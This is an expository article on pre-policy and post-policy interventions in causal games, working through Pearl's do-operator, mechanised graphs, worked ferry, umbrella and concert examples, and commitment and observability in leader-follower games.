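# Pre-policy and post-policy interventions in causal games

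## Games, policies and what it means to intervene

A causal game is a graph of cause and effect in which some of the variables are decisions made by agents with goals. Someone outside the game can change it before the agents settle on their policies, so that they can take the change into account (a pre-policy intervention), or afterwards, so that they carry on as planned (a post-policy intervention). The same change can have quite different effects in the two cases. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain, where the damage that a stoppage at one firm does to the whole chain depends on whether the other firms know about it and how they adapt.

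The terms come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which combines causal models with game theory, two fields that had mostly developed separately. Causal models had rules for interventions but usually included no agents who might respond to them. Game theory described such agents but had no explicit way to mark whether an intervention reaches them before or after they choose their policies.

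### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no path of arrows ever leads back to its own start. Fox borrows a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, about a pavement. The season influences whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Sprinkler and rain both influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Every variable has a probability rule, which gives the chances of its values for each combination of values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying the rules gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

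P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

A graph used only in this way is a Bayesian network, and its arrows represent probabilistic relationships, not causal ones. The statistician Philip Dawid has warned for years against reading more into them. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) points out that the graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same statistical independencies, so we cannot tell them apart using the independencies in passively gathered data. The arrows become causal only when we add a claim about what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

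The do-operator expresses that claim. Writing do(X = x) means that someone outside the system sets X to the value x. The arrows into X disappear, because its usual causes no longer have any say in it, and the rule for X drops out of the product. Every other rule stays as it was. (Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, which asks among other things what a fumigant does to crop yields, has a check mark over the x for the same purpose.)

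Setting a variable differs from seeing it take a value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the year has a dry half and a wet half. The sprinkler runs on 80% of days in the dry half and 20% in the wet half, and it rains on 10% of days in the dry half and 60% in the wet half. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer with 80% probability that it is the dry half, and so should put the chance of rain at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. A passer-by who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so for them the chance of rain is still the year-round average of 35%. In symbols, P(rain | sprinkler = on) is 0.20 and P(rain | do(sprinkler = on)) is 0.35.

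Fixing a value like this is a hard intervention. A soft intervention instead gives the variable a new probability rule, possibly with different parents. A hard intervention is the special case where the new rule gives one value probability 1. A soft intervention can remove an arrow. For example, a timer could run the sprinkler on a random half of all days, whatever the season, so the sprinkler would still vary but would no longer depend on the season. A soft intervention can also add an arrow. In Fox's version, the wetness of the pavement comes to depend directly on the season, perhaps because someone puts up a gazebo at certain times of year.

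All of this assumes, as Fox spells out, that each rule describes a separate, stable mechanism, and that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. For example, turning on a sprinkler does not alter the way rain wets a pavement. The assumption seems safe in that case, but not when some of the mechanisms are agents who can find out what has happened to the others.

### Decisions, payoffs and equilibrium

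A decision does not immediately fit the scheme, because it has no probability distribution from the point of view of the person making it. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, considers whether to take two aspirins for a headache. He needs one distribution for how long the headache will last if he takes the tablets and another for if he does not. He can then choose the action whose distribution he prefers.

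In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) proposed representing a game between several agents as a graph with three kinds of variable. Chance variables, such as rain, have probability rules. Decision variables belong to particular agents and have no such rule. Utility variables also belong to agents, and each assigns a number to the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. An agent's payoff is the sum of its utility variables. An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent knows the value of that parent when choosing. In an example from an earlier version with the same title (Koller and Milch, 2001), Alice is deciding whether to poison a tree that blocks her view of the sea. Her neighbour Bob, who owns the tree, can see whether it is getting sick but not whether she poisoned it, so his decision whether to call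 a tree doctor has an arrow from the tree's health but none from the poisoning.

The arrows between chance variables in such a diagram may represent only correlation, not causation. For a causal game, Hammond and colleagues also require that every assignment of probabilities to the decisions produce a causal graph in the sense above, for which the do-operator gives correct answers.

A small invented game illustrates the remaining terms. A skipper operates a ferry to an island, where someone else runs a café whose only customers are the ferry's passengers. The sea is calm on three days in four. Each morning the skipper looks at the sea and decides whether to sail. The café owner must decide the night before whether to open, without knowing whether the sea will be calm or whether the skipper will sail. The table lists the skipper's payoff first and the café owner's second.

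| | Café open | Café shut |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry sails, sea calm | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Ferry sails, sea rough | −3, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Ferry stays in port | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A decision rule gives the probability of each action an agent can take at one decision, given what the agent observes there. "Sail if the sea is calm, otherwise stay" is a decision rule for the skipper, and so is "toss a coin on calm days and never sail on rough ones". The café owner observes nothing, so the owner's decision rule is a single probability of opening. An agent's policy consists of all that agent's decision rules. Each agent here has one decision, so each policy is a single rule. Alice, who also has to decide whether to build a patio, would need two rules. A policy profile consists of one policy for each agent.

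Once there is a policy profile, every decision has a probability rule just as a chance variable does, and, as Koller and Milch observe, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. It is then a matter of arithmetic to work out EU, the payoff an agent can expect on average. A policy π for agent i is a best response to the others' policies σ if nothing else would have done better:

EU_i(π, σ) ≥ EU_i(π′, σ) for every other policy π′ open to agent i

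A profile in which every agent plays a best response is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium.

Whatever the café does, sailing pays the skipper at least 1 on a calm day and loses money on a rough one, so the skipper sails exactly when the sea is calm. Against that policy, opening earns the café owner 2 on three days in four and loses 2 on the fourth, an average of 1, which beats the 0 from staying shut. The game has one equilibrium, in which the ferry sails only on calm days and the café always opens. The skipper averages 1.5 and the café owner 1.

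### Why a game has more than one answer

In an ordinary causal model, the question of what would happen to the pavement if the sprinkler were on has one answer. The model has a probability rule for every variable, the intervention replaces one of these rules, and the product of the rules gives the new distribution. In a game, some of the rules are missing until the agents choose them, and the agents base their choices on the game, including whatever the intervention will change.

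Suppose the harbour authority keeps the ferry in port, written do(ferry = stays). A ferry in port normally means a rough sea, but an islander can infer nothing about the sea from a ferry that the authority is holding there, so the probability of a rough sea is still 1/4. The effect on the café owner depends on when the news arrives. The owner loses 2 if it comes after the café has opened for the day, but stays shut and gets 0 if it comes the evening before. Both figures are correct answers to "what happens to the café if the ferry stays in port?", because the question doesn't specify what the owner knows when choosing, and nothing in the table or the arrows favours one answer over the other.

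The same gap appears with soft interventions. Suppose the weather changes so that the sea is calm on only one day in four. The skipper's policy stays the same, since it was the best one on every kind of day. If the café owner does not know about the change, the café keeps opening and averages 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, while the skipper averages 0.5. If the owner does know, the café closes and gets 0, and the skipper averages only 0.25 because there is nothing to eat on the island. The owner's knowledge of the change therefore benefits the owner at the skipper's expense.

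Agents also take each other's behaviour into account, so a change to one part of a game can alter behaviour in another. Whether Alice benefits from poisoning the tree depends on what Bob does when he sees a sick tree. If tree doctors became free, Bob would presumably call one as soon as the tree looked sick, and Alice might drop her plan if she heard about the change before deciding. With many agents, there can be many cases in which some know about a change before deciding and others don't.

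A further complication has nothing to do with who knows what. Games often have several equilibria. Change one number in the ferry game, so that sailing on a calm day to a shut café costs the skipper 1 instead of earning 1. The old equilibrium survives, but now there is another in which the ferry never sails and the café never opens, each for fear of the other's absence. There is also a third, in which the skipper sails on two calm days out of three and the café opens one day in three. An order that keeps the ferry in port without warning now costs the café owner 2, nothing, or 2/3 on average, depending on which equilibrium the pair had been playing. Hammond and colleagues accept this and define the answer to a causal question about a game as a set, with one member for each equilibrium. One can then ask whether some effect holds in all of them. (A game may also have no equilibrium of this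 kind at all. Fox shows that this can happen when agents forget what they earlier knew or did.)

The two sorts of answer also need different evidence. We can predict what a surprise order does to the café if we know how the café owner has been behaving, which a few weeks of watching the island would show. Predicting the effect of an announced order requires a theory of how the owner chooses. The usual theory is best response, together with the assumption that everybody knows the game's probabilities and payoffs. Both are strong assumptions about people, and Hammond and colleagues allow for others, such as agents who settle for a policy that is nearly good enough. If the theory is wrong, a prediction about an announced change can fail even though every arrow in the graph is right.

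The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In work on causal graphs, Dawid's 2002 influence diagrams gave each variable an extra parent representing its probability rule (later called a mechanism variable), so that changing the rule became another way of setting a node. His later survey uses a similar device, an indicator node that is either idle or holds the variable at a chosen value, and so shows how the variable got its value. Halbert White and Karim Chalak's settable systems came closer to games. They split each variable into a setting and a response, and they can represent agents who optimise and reach an equilibrium, but the modeller has to specify how the agents choose, including how they settle on one equilibrium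 among several. Hammond and colleagues note that Dawid had not examined how the added nodes might depend on one another. In a game they do, since the café owner chooses a rule for opening in response to the skipper's rule for sailing and the odds of a calm sea.

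## Intervening before or after policies are chosen

The question about the ferry game had two answers because the game's graph could not represent what the café owner knew when choosing. Hammond and colleagues deal with this by adding the choice of policies to the graph. In this larger graph, which they call a mechanised graph, each kind of intervention changes a different sort of variable.

### Building the graph

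The ferry game has five object-level variables, meaning variables of the game itself: the sea, the ferry, the café and the two payoffs. The sea has an arrow into the ferry because the skipper looks at the sea before choosing. The sea, the ferry and the café all have arrows into the skipper's payoff. The café owner's payoff depends only on the ferry and the café.

To mechanise the graph, we first give each of the five variables a new parent, called a mechanism variable, whose value is the probability rule for the original variable. The sea's mechanism variable has the value "calm on three days in four". A payoff's mechanism is that agent's payoff table, and a decision's mechanism is its decision rule. For example, the ferry's mechanism could have the value "sail if the sea is calm, otherwise stay". Multiplying the rules gives the same probabilities as before, but the graph now includes the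 rules as things that someone could change.

We then draw arrows between the mechanisms. The arrows run only into decision rules, because agents choose their rules based on the rest of the game, while the probability of a calm sea doesn't depend on anyone's choices. If the agents play best responses, there are six arrows.

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable | Decision rules with an arrow from that mechanism |
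|---|---|---|
| Sea | Odds of a calm sea | Skipper's and café owner's |
| Ferry | Skipper's decision rule | Café owner's |
| Café | Café owner's decision rule | Skipper's |
| Skipper's payoff | Skipper's payoff table | Skipper's |
| Café owner's payoff | Café owner's payoff table | Café owner's |

Each decision rule has an arrow to the other, which makes a loop. An ordinary causal graph can't contain a loop, but a mechanised graph can, because each agent's best rule may depend on the other's. There is no arrow from the café owner's payoff table to the skipper's rule, because the owner's payoffs matter to the skipper only through their effect on the owner's rule.

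There is an arrow from the café owner's rule to the skipper's, even though the skipper sails on calm days whatever the café does. An arrow means that the dependence exists for some values of the other mechanisms, and with a different payoff table the skipper would care about the café. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, that no change in the one mechanism could ever alter the agent's choice of rule. Hammond and colleagues call a mechanism relevant to a decision rule when there should be an arrow from the mechanism to the rule.

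For best responses they also prove a test of relevance that needs only the graph. The proof, which Fox sets out in full, starts from the average payoff that the agent is trying to maximise. This is a sum, over everything the agent might observe, do and receive, of

P(observation) × π(action | observation) × P(payoff | action, observation) × payoff

The agent chooses π. If a mechanism can't alter either of the other two probabilities, the agent faces the same sum whatever value that mechanism takes, and so has the same best responses. The arrow from the odds of a calm sea to the skipper's rule depends on the first of these probabilities. The odds affect which rules are best responses only if the sea is never rough, because any plan for rough days, including a plan to sail, is then as good as any other. Otherwise the odds make no difference, since the skipper sees the sea before deciding.

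So far the graph shows what each decision rule depends on but not how the agent chooses it, so Hammond and colleagues add a rationality relation for each decision. For each combination of values of the mechanisms with arrows into the decision rule, the relation lists the rules the agent might choose. Each list contains at least one rule, and may contain several because the agent can be indifferent between them. With best-response relations, the list contains the rules that maximise the agent's average payoff. Other relations could describe less rational agents, such as one who always tosses a coin.

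A policy profile in which every decision rule is on its list is a rational outcome. When each agent has one decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are exactly the equilibria. (An agent with several decisions may have rules that are each best given the others, even though a different policy would be better overall.)

### Two procedures

A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable, and a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable. One definition covers both. In the journal version, the answer to the question of how probable an event x is under an intervention I is the set

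{ P^π(x_I) : π ∈ R(M_I) }

Here M_I is the mechanised game M after the intervention, R(M_I) is the set of its rational outcomes, and P^π(x_I) is the probability of x under the intervention when the agents follow the policy profile π. Each rational outcome gives one probability, though some may be equal.

A post-policy intervention leaves the mechanisms alone, so R(M_I) = R(M) and we can solve the game before intervening. A pre-policy intervention can change R, so we must intervene before solving the game. If it changes a payoff table or the odds of a chance event, the agents' rationality relations stay the same but take new inputs. If it changes a decision rule, it replaces that decision's rationality relation with a new one, and the other agents respond to whichever rule results.

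In the version of the ferry game where the skipper loses 1 on a calm trip to a shut café, the café owner's loss from a surprise order depended on which of three equilibria the pair had been playing. An announced order instead fixes the skipper's decision rule at "always stay". The owner's only best response is then to keep the café shut, so the set of answers contains only 0.

An announced change can also increase the number of answers. The original payoffs give a single equilibrium, but this changes if the harbour authority makes the skipper publish a timetable that ignores the weather, a pre-policy intervention that leaves the skipper some choice. Sailing every day then earns the skipper 0.75 on average if the café is open and loses 0.25 if it is shut. There are now three equilibria. In the first, the ferry sails daily and the café opens, which gives the owner 2 instead of the earlier 1.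 In the second, the ferry never sails and the café never opens, and in the third, both the skipper and the owner randomise. The owner gets 0 in each of these last two. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the islanders will reach. We can report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria if we have grounds to.

The size of an effect is also harder to define for a pre-policy intervention. With a post-policy intervention, we can take each equilibrium and subtract the outcome before the intervention from the outcome after it. A pre-policy intervention produces a new game with its own equilibria, and the definition gives no way to match them to the old ones. We therefore can't give a single figure for how much the café owner gained from the timetable without a further assumption about how the islanders get from one equilibrium to another.

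The same split exists in game trees, the more traditional way of drawing a game, in which each branch is a possible course of play. Hammond and colleagues show that one can change the probabilities in the tree before or after the agents choose their strategies. But a tree puts all events in a single order, so a new rule for an event can depend only on earlier events in the tree. Trees also lack the arrows between mechanisms that show which decision rules we need to work out again.

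One intervention can combine pre-policy and post-policy changes. For example, the authority might announce a timetable and later cancel a sailing without notice. Some agents may also know about a change while others don't, and Fox calls the change visible to the agents who have a chance to adapt to it.

### Three easy mistakes

Hammond and colleagues remark that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in the information agents have when they make their decisions, not in the order of play. Suppose the harbour authority decides in January to hold the ferry in port on 1 July and tells nobody. The café owner opens on 1 July as usual and loses 2. The order is a post-policy intervention, although the authority made it six months earlier, because the owner could not take it into account when choosing a rule. If the authority instead publishes the order in June, the owner can take it into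 account, so it is pre-policy, even if the café is already open and the ferry's engine is running when the harbour master steps in.

After a post-policy intervention, agents keep their decision rules, but their actions can still change, because a rule can prescribe different actions for different observations. If the sea turns rough and nobody has warned the skipper, the ferry still stays in port, because the skipper looks at the sea and follows the old rule. Over a season of worse weather, the ferry will sail less often even though the skipper's policy is the same, and a visitor might mistake this for adaptation to the new climate. To find evidence of adaptation, the visitor would have to check whether the skipper now acts differently after seeing the same thing. The café owner sees nothing before deciding, so any change in how often the café opens, beyond chance variation, would be a change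 of policy.

The third mistake is to treat discovering that an agent uses a certain rule as equivalent to making the agent use it. Hammond and colleagues model a discovery by keeping only the equilibria that fit the observation. They model an imposed rule by cutting the arrows into the decision rule, fixing its value and letting everyone else respond. In the version of the ferry game with three equilibria, suppose we learn that the skipper sails on two calm days out of three. Only the equilibrium in which the café opens one day in three fits this, because at any other frequency the skipper would strictly prefer either to sail on every calm day or never to sail. The skipper's average payoff in that equilibrium is 0. Now suppose the harbour authority imposes the same rule. The ferry still sails on half of all days, which leaves the café owner indifferent about opening, so any frequency of opening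 is a best response. The skipper's average payoff could then be anything from −0.5, if the café never opens, to 1, if it always does.

The skipper behaves the same way in both cases, but the behaviour is evidence about the café only if the skipper chose it. If the authority imposed it, it is evidence only of the authority's wishes, just as we learn nothing about the season by turning on a sprinkler ourselves. In the original game, the skipper always sails on calm days, so no equilibrium fits the observation that the ferry never sails. The set of answers is therefore empty, and anyone who did see the ferry never sail would have to conclude that the model was wrong. If the authority imposes the same rule in this game, there is an answer, which is that the café shuts.

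### One agent and an umbrella

In the same remark, Hammond and colleagues compare giving a variable a new probability rule directly with setting its mechanism variable, as Dawid did. They call the two "essentially equivalent" when there is only one agent, but possibly very different when there are several. Fox repeats the claim. Both add the condition that the single agent has sufficient recall, which roughly means that it can settle its decision rules one at a time, without circular dependence between them. An agent with only one decision always has sufficient recall.

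A small example, again with invented numbers, is enough to test the claim. Each morning, someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella before they can see the weather. The probability of rain is 0.2. Carrying the umbrella lowers their utility by 1 whether or not it rains, and getting wet lowers it by 4. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore lowers their expected utility by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so they leave it at home.

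If a post-policy intervention makes rain certain, this person still leaves the umbrella at home, gets wet and loses 4. If the intervention is pre-policy, they carry the umbrella and lose 1. The two interventions give different results even though there is only one agent with one decision. The arrow from the odds of rain to the decision rule is enough to make the results differ, and such arrows exist even when a single agent optimises. The claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about one agent, though it would be right if no arrows ran between the mechanisms, as in Dawid's diagrams.

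The size of the difference depends on how much the probability of rain changes. If the new probability is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4p and carrying it has a loss of 1, so carrying it is better once p exceeds 1/4. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.24, the expected loss is the same whether or not the change is announced, because the umbrella stays at home either way. If it rises to 0.5, the expected loss is 2 without an announcement and 1 with one. In general, advance notice reduces the expected loss by 4p − 1 when p exceeds 1/4 and makes no difference otherwise.

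Notice never makes this person worse off, and the same is true of any lone agent who optimises, provided that the old policy is still available. Let EU′(π) be the average payoff from policy π once the change is in force. Call the policy that was best before the change π_old, and the one the agent chooses on hearing of the change π_new. Since π_new is the best available policy in the changed game,

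EU′(π_new) ≥ EU′(π) for every available policy π

And since π_old is one of the available policies,

EU′(π_new) ≥ EU′(π_old)

The left-hand side is the pre-policy payoff and the right-hand side is the post-policy payoff. In the umbrella case they are −1 and −4.

The argument works even if the agent was originally indifferent between several policies. If the probability of rain had been exactly 1/4, carrying the umbrella and leaving it would both have given an average loss of 1. Making rain certain without warning would then give a loss anywhere from 1 to 4, depending on the person's existing policy. If the change were announced, the loss would be 1. So even with a single agent, the post-policy answer can be a set of several numbers, none better for the agent than the pre-policy answer.

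If the agent accepts any policy within ε of the best, the inequality weakens by ε, and adapting can do up to ε worse than keeping the old policy. The inequality also depends on the old policy staying available. The compulsory timetable in the ferry game breaks this condition, because the skipper can no longer sail only on calm days. The agent must also be told the truth. Someone who is wrongly told that it will rain, and carries an umbrella through a week of sunshine, is worse off for adapting.

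With several agents, the proof still works for one agent at a time if the others' policies stay fixed. It fails once the others adapt too, because π_new and π_old are then played against different policies. For example, the skipper lost more from the rougher weather when the café owner knew about it and closed the café. Adaptation can even leave every agent worse off, as in some road networks.

### When the two answers must agree

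The definition is enough to work out in advance when the distinction can be ignored. When an intervention gives a variable V a new probability rule, the pre-policy and post-policy versions both end by multiplying that rule by the rules for all the other variables. The rules for the other chance events and payoffs are the same in both versions, so the answers can differ only if the agents use different rules for their other decisions.

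In the post-policy version, those decision rules come from the equilibria of the original game. In the pre-policy version, they come from applying the rationality relations again with V's mechanism at its new value. If that mechanism has no arrow into any other decision rule, every other agent's relation gives the same list of rules as before. In that case, if V is a chance event or a payoff, the equilibria are also the same as in the original game, because the lists determine them.

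When V is itself a decision, the argument needs one more step, because imposing a new rule on V removes the original game's requirement that V's rule be on its list. Removing this requirement doesn't allow any new combinations of the other decision rules. V's list always contains at least one rule, whatever the other agents do, and none of the other decision rules depends on which rule V uses. Any combination of the other rules that satisfies their own relations was therefore already part of some rational outcome of the original game, so the two answers agree.

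So the answers must agree if no directed path runs from the changed mechanism to another decision rule. Checking for a single arrow is enough, because only decision rules receive arrows from other mechanisms, so any such path has to begin with an arrow into one. In the ferry game, every mechanism has an arrow into another decision rule, so there is no intervention for which the graph alone guarantees that the answers agree.

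The reverse doesn't hold, because a path means only that the answers may differ. They were the same when the probability of rain rose from 0.2 to 0.24. The answers are also the same for anything that the agents' decisions cannot affect, whatever arrows the graph contains. For example, if an intervention makes rain certain, the probability of rain is 1 whether or not anyone knows about the intervention.

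An arrow from the odds of rain to the decision rule sometimes makes little practical difference. Suppose that the person with the umbrella can now look out of a window and see whether it is raining before going out. The best rule is to carry the umbrella only when it is raining, which gives an average loss of 0.2. If rain becomes certain without warning, they carry the umbrella every day under the old rule, for a loss of 1, just as if they had known. The arrow is still there, for the same reason as in the skipper's case. Someone who lives where it never rains could have "leave the umbrella at home even in the rain" as a rule and lose nothing by it. If rain then became certain, that person's loss would be 4 without notice and 1 with it.

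Hammond and colleagues also consider a stricter relation, subgame perfection, which requires agents to plan sensibly even for situations that never arise. The arrow disappears under this relation. Whether two mechanisms are connected can therefore depend on how rational we assume the agents are, as well as on the game.

The condition also shows that a narrower version of the claim about single agents holds. If a single agent has only one decision and the intervention is on that decision, the pre-policy and post-policy answers must agree, because there is no other decision rule for an arrow to reach. For example, forcing the person in the windowless house to carry an umbrella lowers their utility by 1, whether or not they hear of it beforehand.

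With two decisions, even an intervention on a decision can have different results depending on whether it comes before or after the policy is chosen. Suppose someone decides on Monday whether to buy a concert ticket for 10, and on Saturday whether to go. The concert is worth 30 to them if they have a ticket, and going without one means a wasted journey. The best policy is to buy the ticket and go, for a net gain of 20. Now suppose somebody keeps them at home on Saturday. If they don't know this on Monday, they buy the ticket and lose 10, whereas if they do know, they don't buy it and end up with 0.

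This agent has sufficient recall. On Saturday they need to know only whether they have a ticket, not what rule they followed in buying it, so the decision rules don't form a cycle. But Monday's best choice depends on Saturday's rule, so an arrow runs from the later decision rule to the earlier one. An intervention on Monday's decision causes no such trouble, as long as the agent has a sensible plan for a Saturday without a ticket. If the box office refuses to sell them one, they stay at home on Saturday and end up with 0, whether or not they expected the refusal.

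## A commitment in a two-player game

A lone optimising agent can't gain from having someone else fix one of their decisions, because they could have acted that way anyway. When there is a second agent in the game, they sometimes can gain. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) illustrates this with a game from Letchford and Conitzer. A leader chooses between T and B, the top and bottom rows of the table, and a follower chooses between L and R, the left and right columns. Neither sees the other's choice. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

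| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B whatever the follower does, so she plays T. The follower's best response to T is L, so the only equilibrium is (T, L), in which the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. The leader would much prefer the follower to play R, but R is better for him than L only if she is fairly likely to play B.

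Now suppose something forces the leader to play B. If this happens after both agents have chosen their policies, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues put her payoff at 2 here, but their table gives 1.) If the follower knows about it when choosing his policy, he plays R and the leader gets 3. She is therefore 1 worse off than at the equilibrium in the first case and 1 better off in the second. Playing B lowers her payoff by 1 in both cases, but in the second the follower's switch from L to R raises it by 2.

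Game theorists call the second case a commitment. The leader ties herself to a decision rule, and the follower knows the rule when he chooses his own. The commitment has to be binding because, once the follower has chosen R, the leader could get 4 by playing T, and a follower who thinks she is still free to do that will go back to L. If the leader only promises to play B, she still chooses her rule by best response, and the equilibrium is the same as before.

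### The two interventions on the graph

In the game's graph, each decision has an arrow into both payoffs, and no arrow connects the decisions. The arrows between the mechanisms are the same as in the ferry game, except that this game has no variable for the sea.

The post-policy intervention cuts the arrow from the leader's decision rule to her decision and sets the decision to B. Its effects follow the arrows out of her decision, which both end at payoffs, so the follower's behaviour can't change. The pre-policy intervention cuts the arrows into her decision rule, from her payoff table and the follower's rule, and sets the rule to "always B". The arrow from her rule to the follower's rule is still there, so we have to work out his best response again.

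That arrow means that the follower knows the leader's rule, not that he sees her action. The difference matters when the rule involves chance. Suppose the leader commits to choosing between T and B by tossing a fair coin. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.5 from L and 1 from R, so he plays R and the leader averages (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. If the coin toss is instead a post-policy intervention, he keeps playing L and she averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

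If the follower also saw how the coin landed, the graph would need an arrow from the leader's decision to his. He would play L after T and R after B, and her average payoff would be only 2.5. The commitment gives her 1 more than that because he knows that she is tossing a coin but doesn't know the result.

The leader can do slightly better than a coin toss. Course slides from Duke University describe a general method for finding her best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, she finds her best rule among those that make him willing to take that action, and then she chooses the best of these rules. Let p be the probability that she plays T. The follower's expected payoff is p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so he is willing to play R as long as p is at most 2/3. If he plays R, the leader gets 3 + p on average, which is at most 3.67. If he plays L, she gets 1 + p, which is at most 2.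 Her best commitment is therefore to play T with probability 2/3.

| Leader's decision rule | Payoffs if the follower doesn't know | Payoffs if the follower knows |
|---|---|---|
| Always T | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| T two times in three | 1.67, 0.67 | 3.67, 0.67 (if he plays R) |
| Coin toss | 1.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 1 |
| Always B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Knowing the rule never hurts the follower, since he is the only one adapting, but he can still be worse off than he would be without a commitment. He gets 1 at the equilibrium and 0.67 under the leader's best commitment.

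If the leader commits to playing T exactly two-thirds of the time, the follower is indifferent between L and R. The pre-policy answer for her expected payoff is then any value from 1.67 to 3.67, and she gets 3.67 only if he always chooses R. She can avoid relying on that by playing T 66% of the time, which makes R strictly better for him and gives her 3.66.

The usual version of the game, which the Duke slides use, has the same problem with the coin toss. The follower gets 1 instead of 2 from (B, R), so L and R each give him an average of 0.5 against a coin toss, and the leader's average could be anything from 1.5 to 3.5. If she plays T 49% of the time, she can be sure of an average of 3.49.

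### When commitment pays

Mishra and colleagues work through calculations like these but don't prove a general theorem about when commitment pays. There is an older one for two-player games. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compare games in which both players choose at once with versions in which one of them commits first and the other plays a best reply. They find that, as a set, the leader's payoffs are at least as high as her payoffs in the equilibria of the original game. (Either version may have several equilibria.)

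The leader's highest payoff can't fall, because she can commit to the rule she uses in her favourite equilibrium. The follower's rule in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if he uses it she gets the same payoff as before. Another commitment may give her a higher payoff.

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Suppose the mediator tells the follower to play R. He obeys because R is a best response to the probabilities of the leader's actions, given that he was told to play R. The leader could commit to playing her actions with those same probabilities. Her payoff with the mediator is an average over the follower's possible recommendations, so for at least one of them this commitment gives her at least that average, provided that he breaks ties in her favour.

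The guarantee can fail if the leader can't randomise. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty gets 1 if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and −1 if he dives the right way, and the goalkeeper gets the opposite. At the equilibrium both choose sides at random, and each averages 0. If something forces the kicker to shoot left and the goalkeeper doesn't know, the kicker still averages 0. If the goalkeeper does know, the kicker gets −1. So a known commitment can also be worse for the leader than a hidden one. If the kicker could commit to a coin toss instead, he would still average 0 even if the goalkeeper knew.

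Randomising matters in the leader-follower game too. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), which builds on von Stengel and Zamir's work, shows that in two-player games without certain kinds of ties, if the leader's best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's best response form an equilibrium. So if her best commitment in such a game beats every equilibrium, it must be randomised. For example, "always B" makes the follower strictly prefer R, so the leader can mix in some T while the follower still plays R, and each increase in the probability of T raises her payoff.

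### If the follower can't see clearly

So far the follower has either known about the commitment for certain or known nothing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studies the intermediate case, where the leader moves first and the follower sees her move imperfectly. He finds that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

In the game above, suppose the leader chooses an action that she can't take back, and the follower then gets a signal of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for her to play T, which gives her 2, just as if he had seen nothing. He expects T, so he treats any signal of B as an error and plays L regardless, and she has no reason to change. Always playing B isn't an equilibrium, because he would expect B, treat any signal of T as an error and play R regardless,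 so she could switch to T and get 4 instead of 3.

This argument holds for any signal that is sometimes wrong, however accurate it is. With a perfect signal, the follower would see T only if the leader had played it, so he could respond to T with L and deter her from switching.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the perfectly observed outcome when the noise is small.

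The leader-follower game has one as well. With a 1% error rate, the leader plays B about 98% of the time. The follower always plays R after a signal of B, and plays R about 49% of the time after a signal of T. A signal of T is correct with probability 2/3, because the leader plays T about 2% of the time and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. L and R then give the follower the same expected payoff, so he is willing to randomise. The leader is also willing to randomise, because she expects 2.99 from either action.

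Unlike in Bagwell's argument, the follower is slightly unsure what the leader will do, so he has a reason to take the signal into account. Because he does, she has a reason to play B.

We can also work out how much noise this equilibrium can stand. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader's payoff is

3 − ε/(1 − 2ε)

which is about 2.88 when ε is 10% and 2.5 when it is 25%. Above 25% the equilibrium disappears. The leader is willing to play B only if doing so makes R at least 50 percentage points more likely, and a worse signal can't make that much difference. The only equilibrium left is (T, L), which pays her 2.

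So a little noise lowers the leader's payoff only slightly in this equilibrium, but the reply doesn't show that the players will reach it. The equilibrium in which the follower ignores the signal also exists at every level of noise. When the error rate is 1%, there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader nearly always plays T and gets 2.01. She could therefore get 2, 2.01 or 2.99 when her commitment is almost perfectly visible, whereas she gets 3 from a perfectly visible commitment to B.

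Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find a similar result for games with more players. When the noise is small, the game still has an equilibrium close to at least one sensible outcome of the noiseless game, except in special cases that depend on exact coincidences between payoffs.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in the quality of the second mover's signal. The experimenters found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. This suggests he was wrong about how people behave in such games, though his reasoning about equilibria without randomising still holds.

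The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing leads to the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable. The reason resembles Bagwell's, since a follower who is already sure of the leader's action would not pay to observe it.

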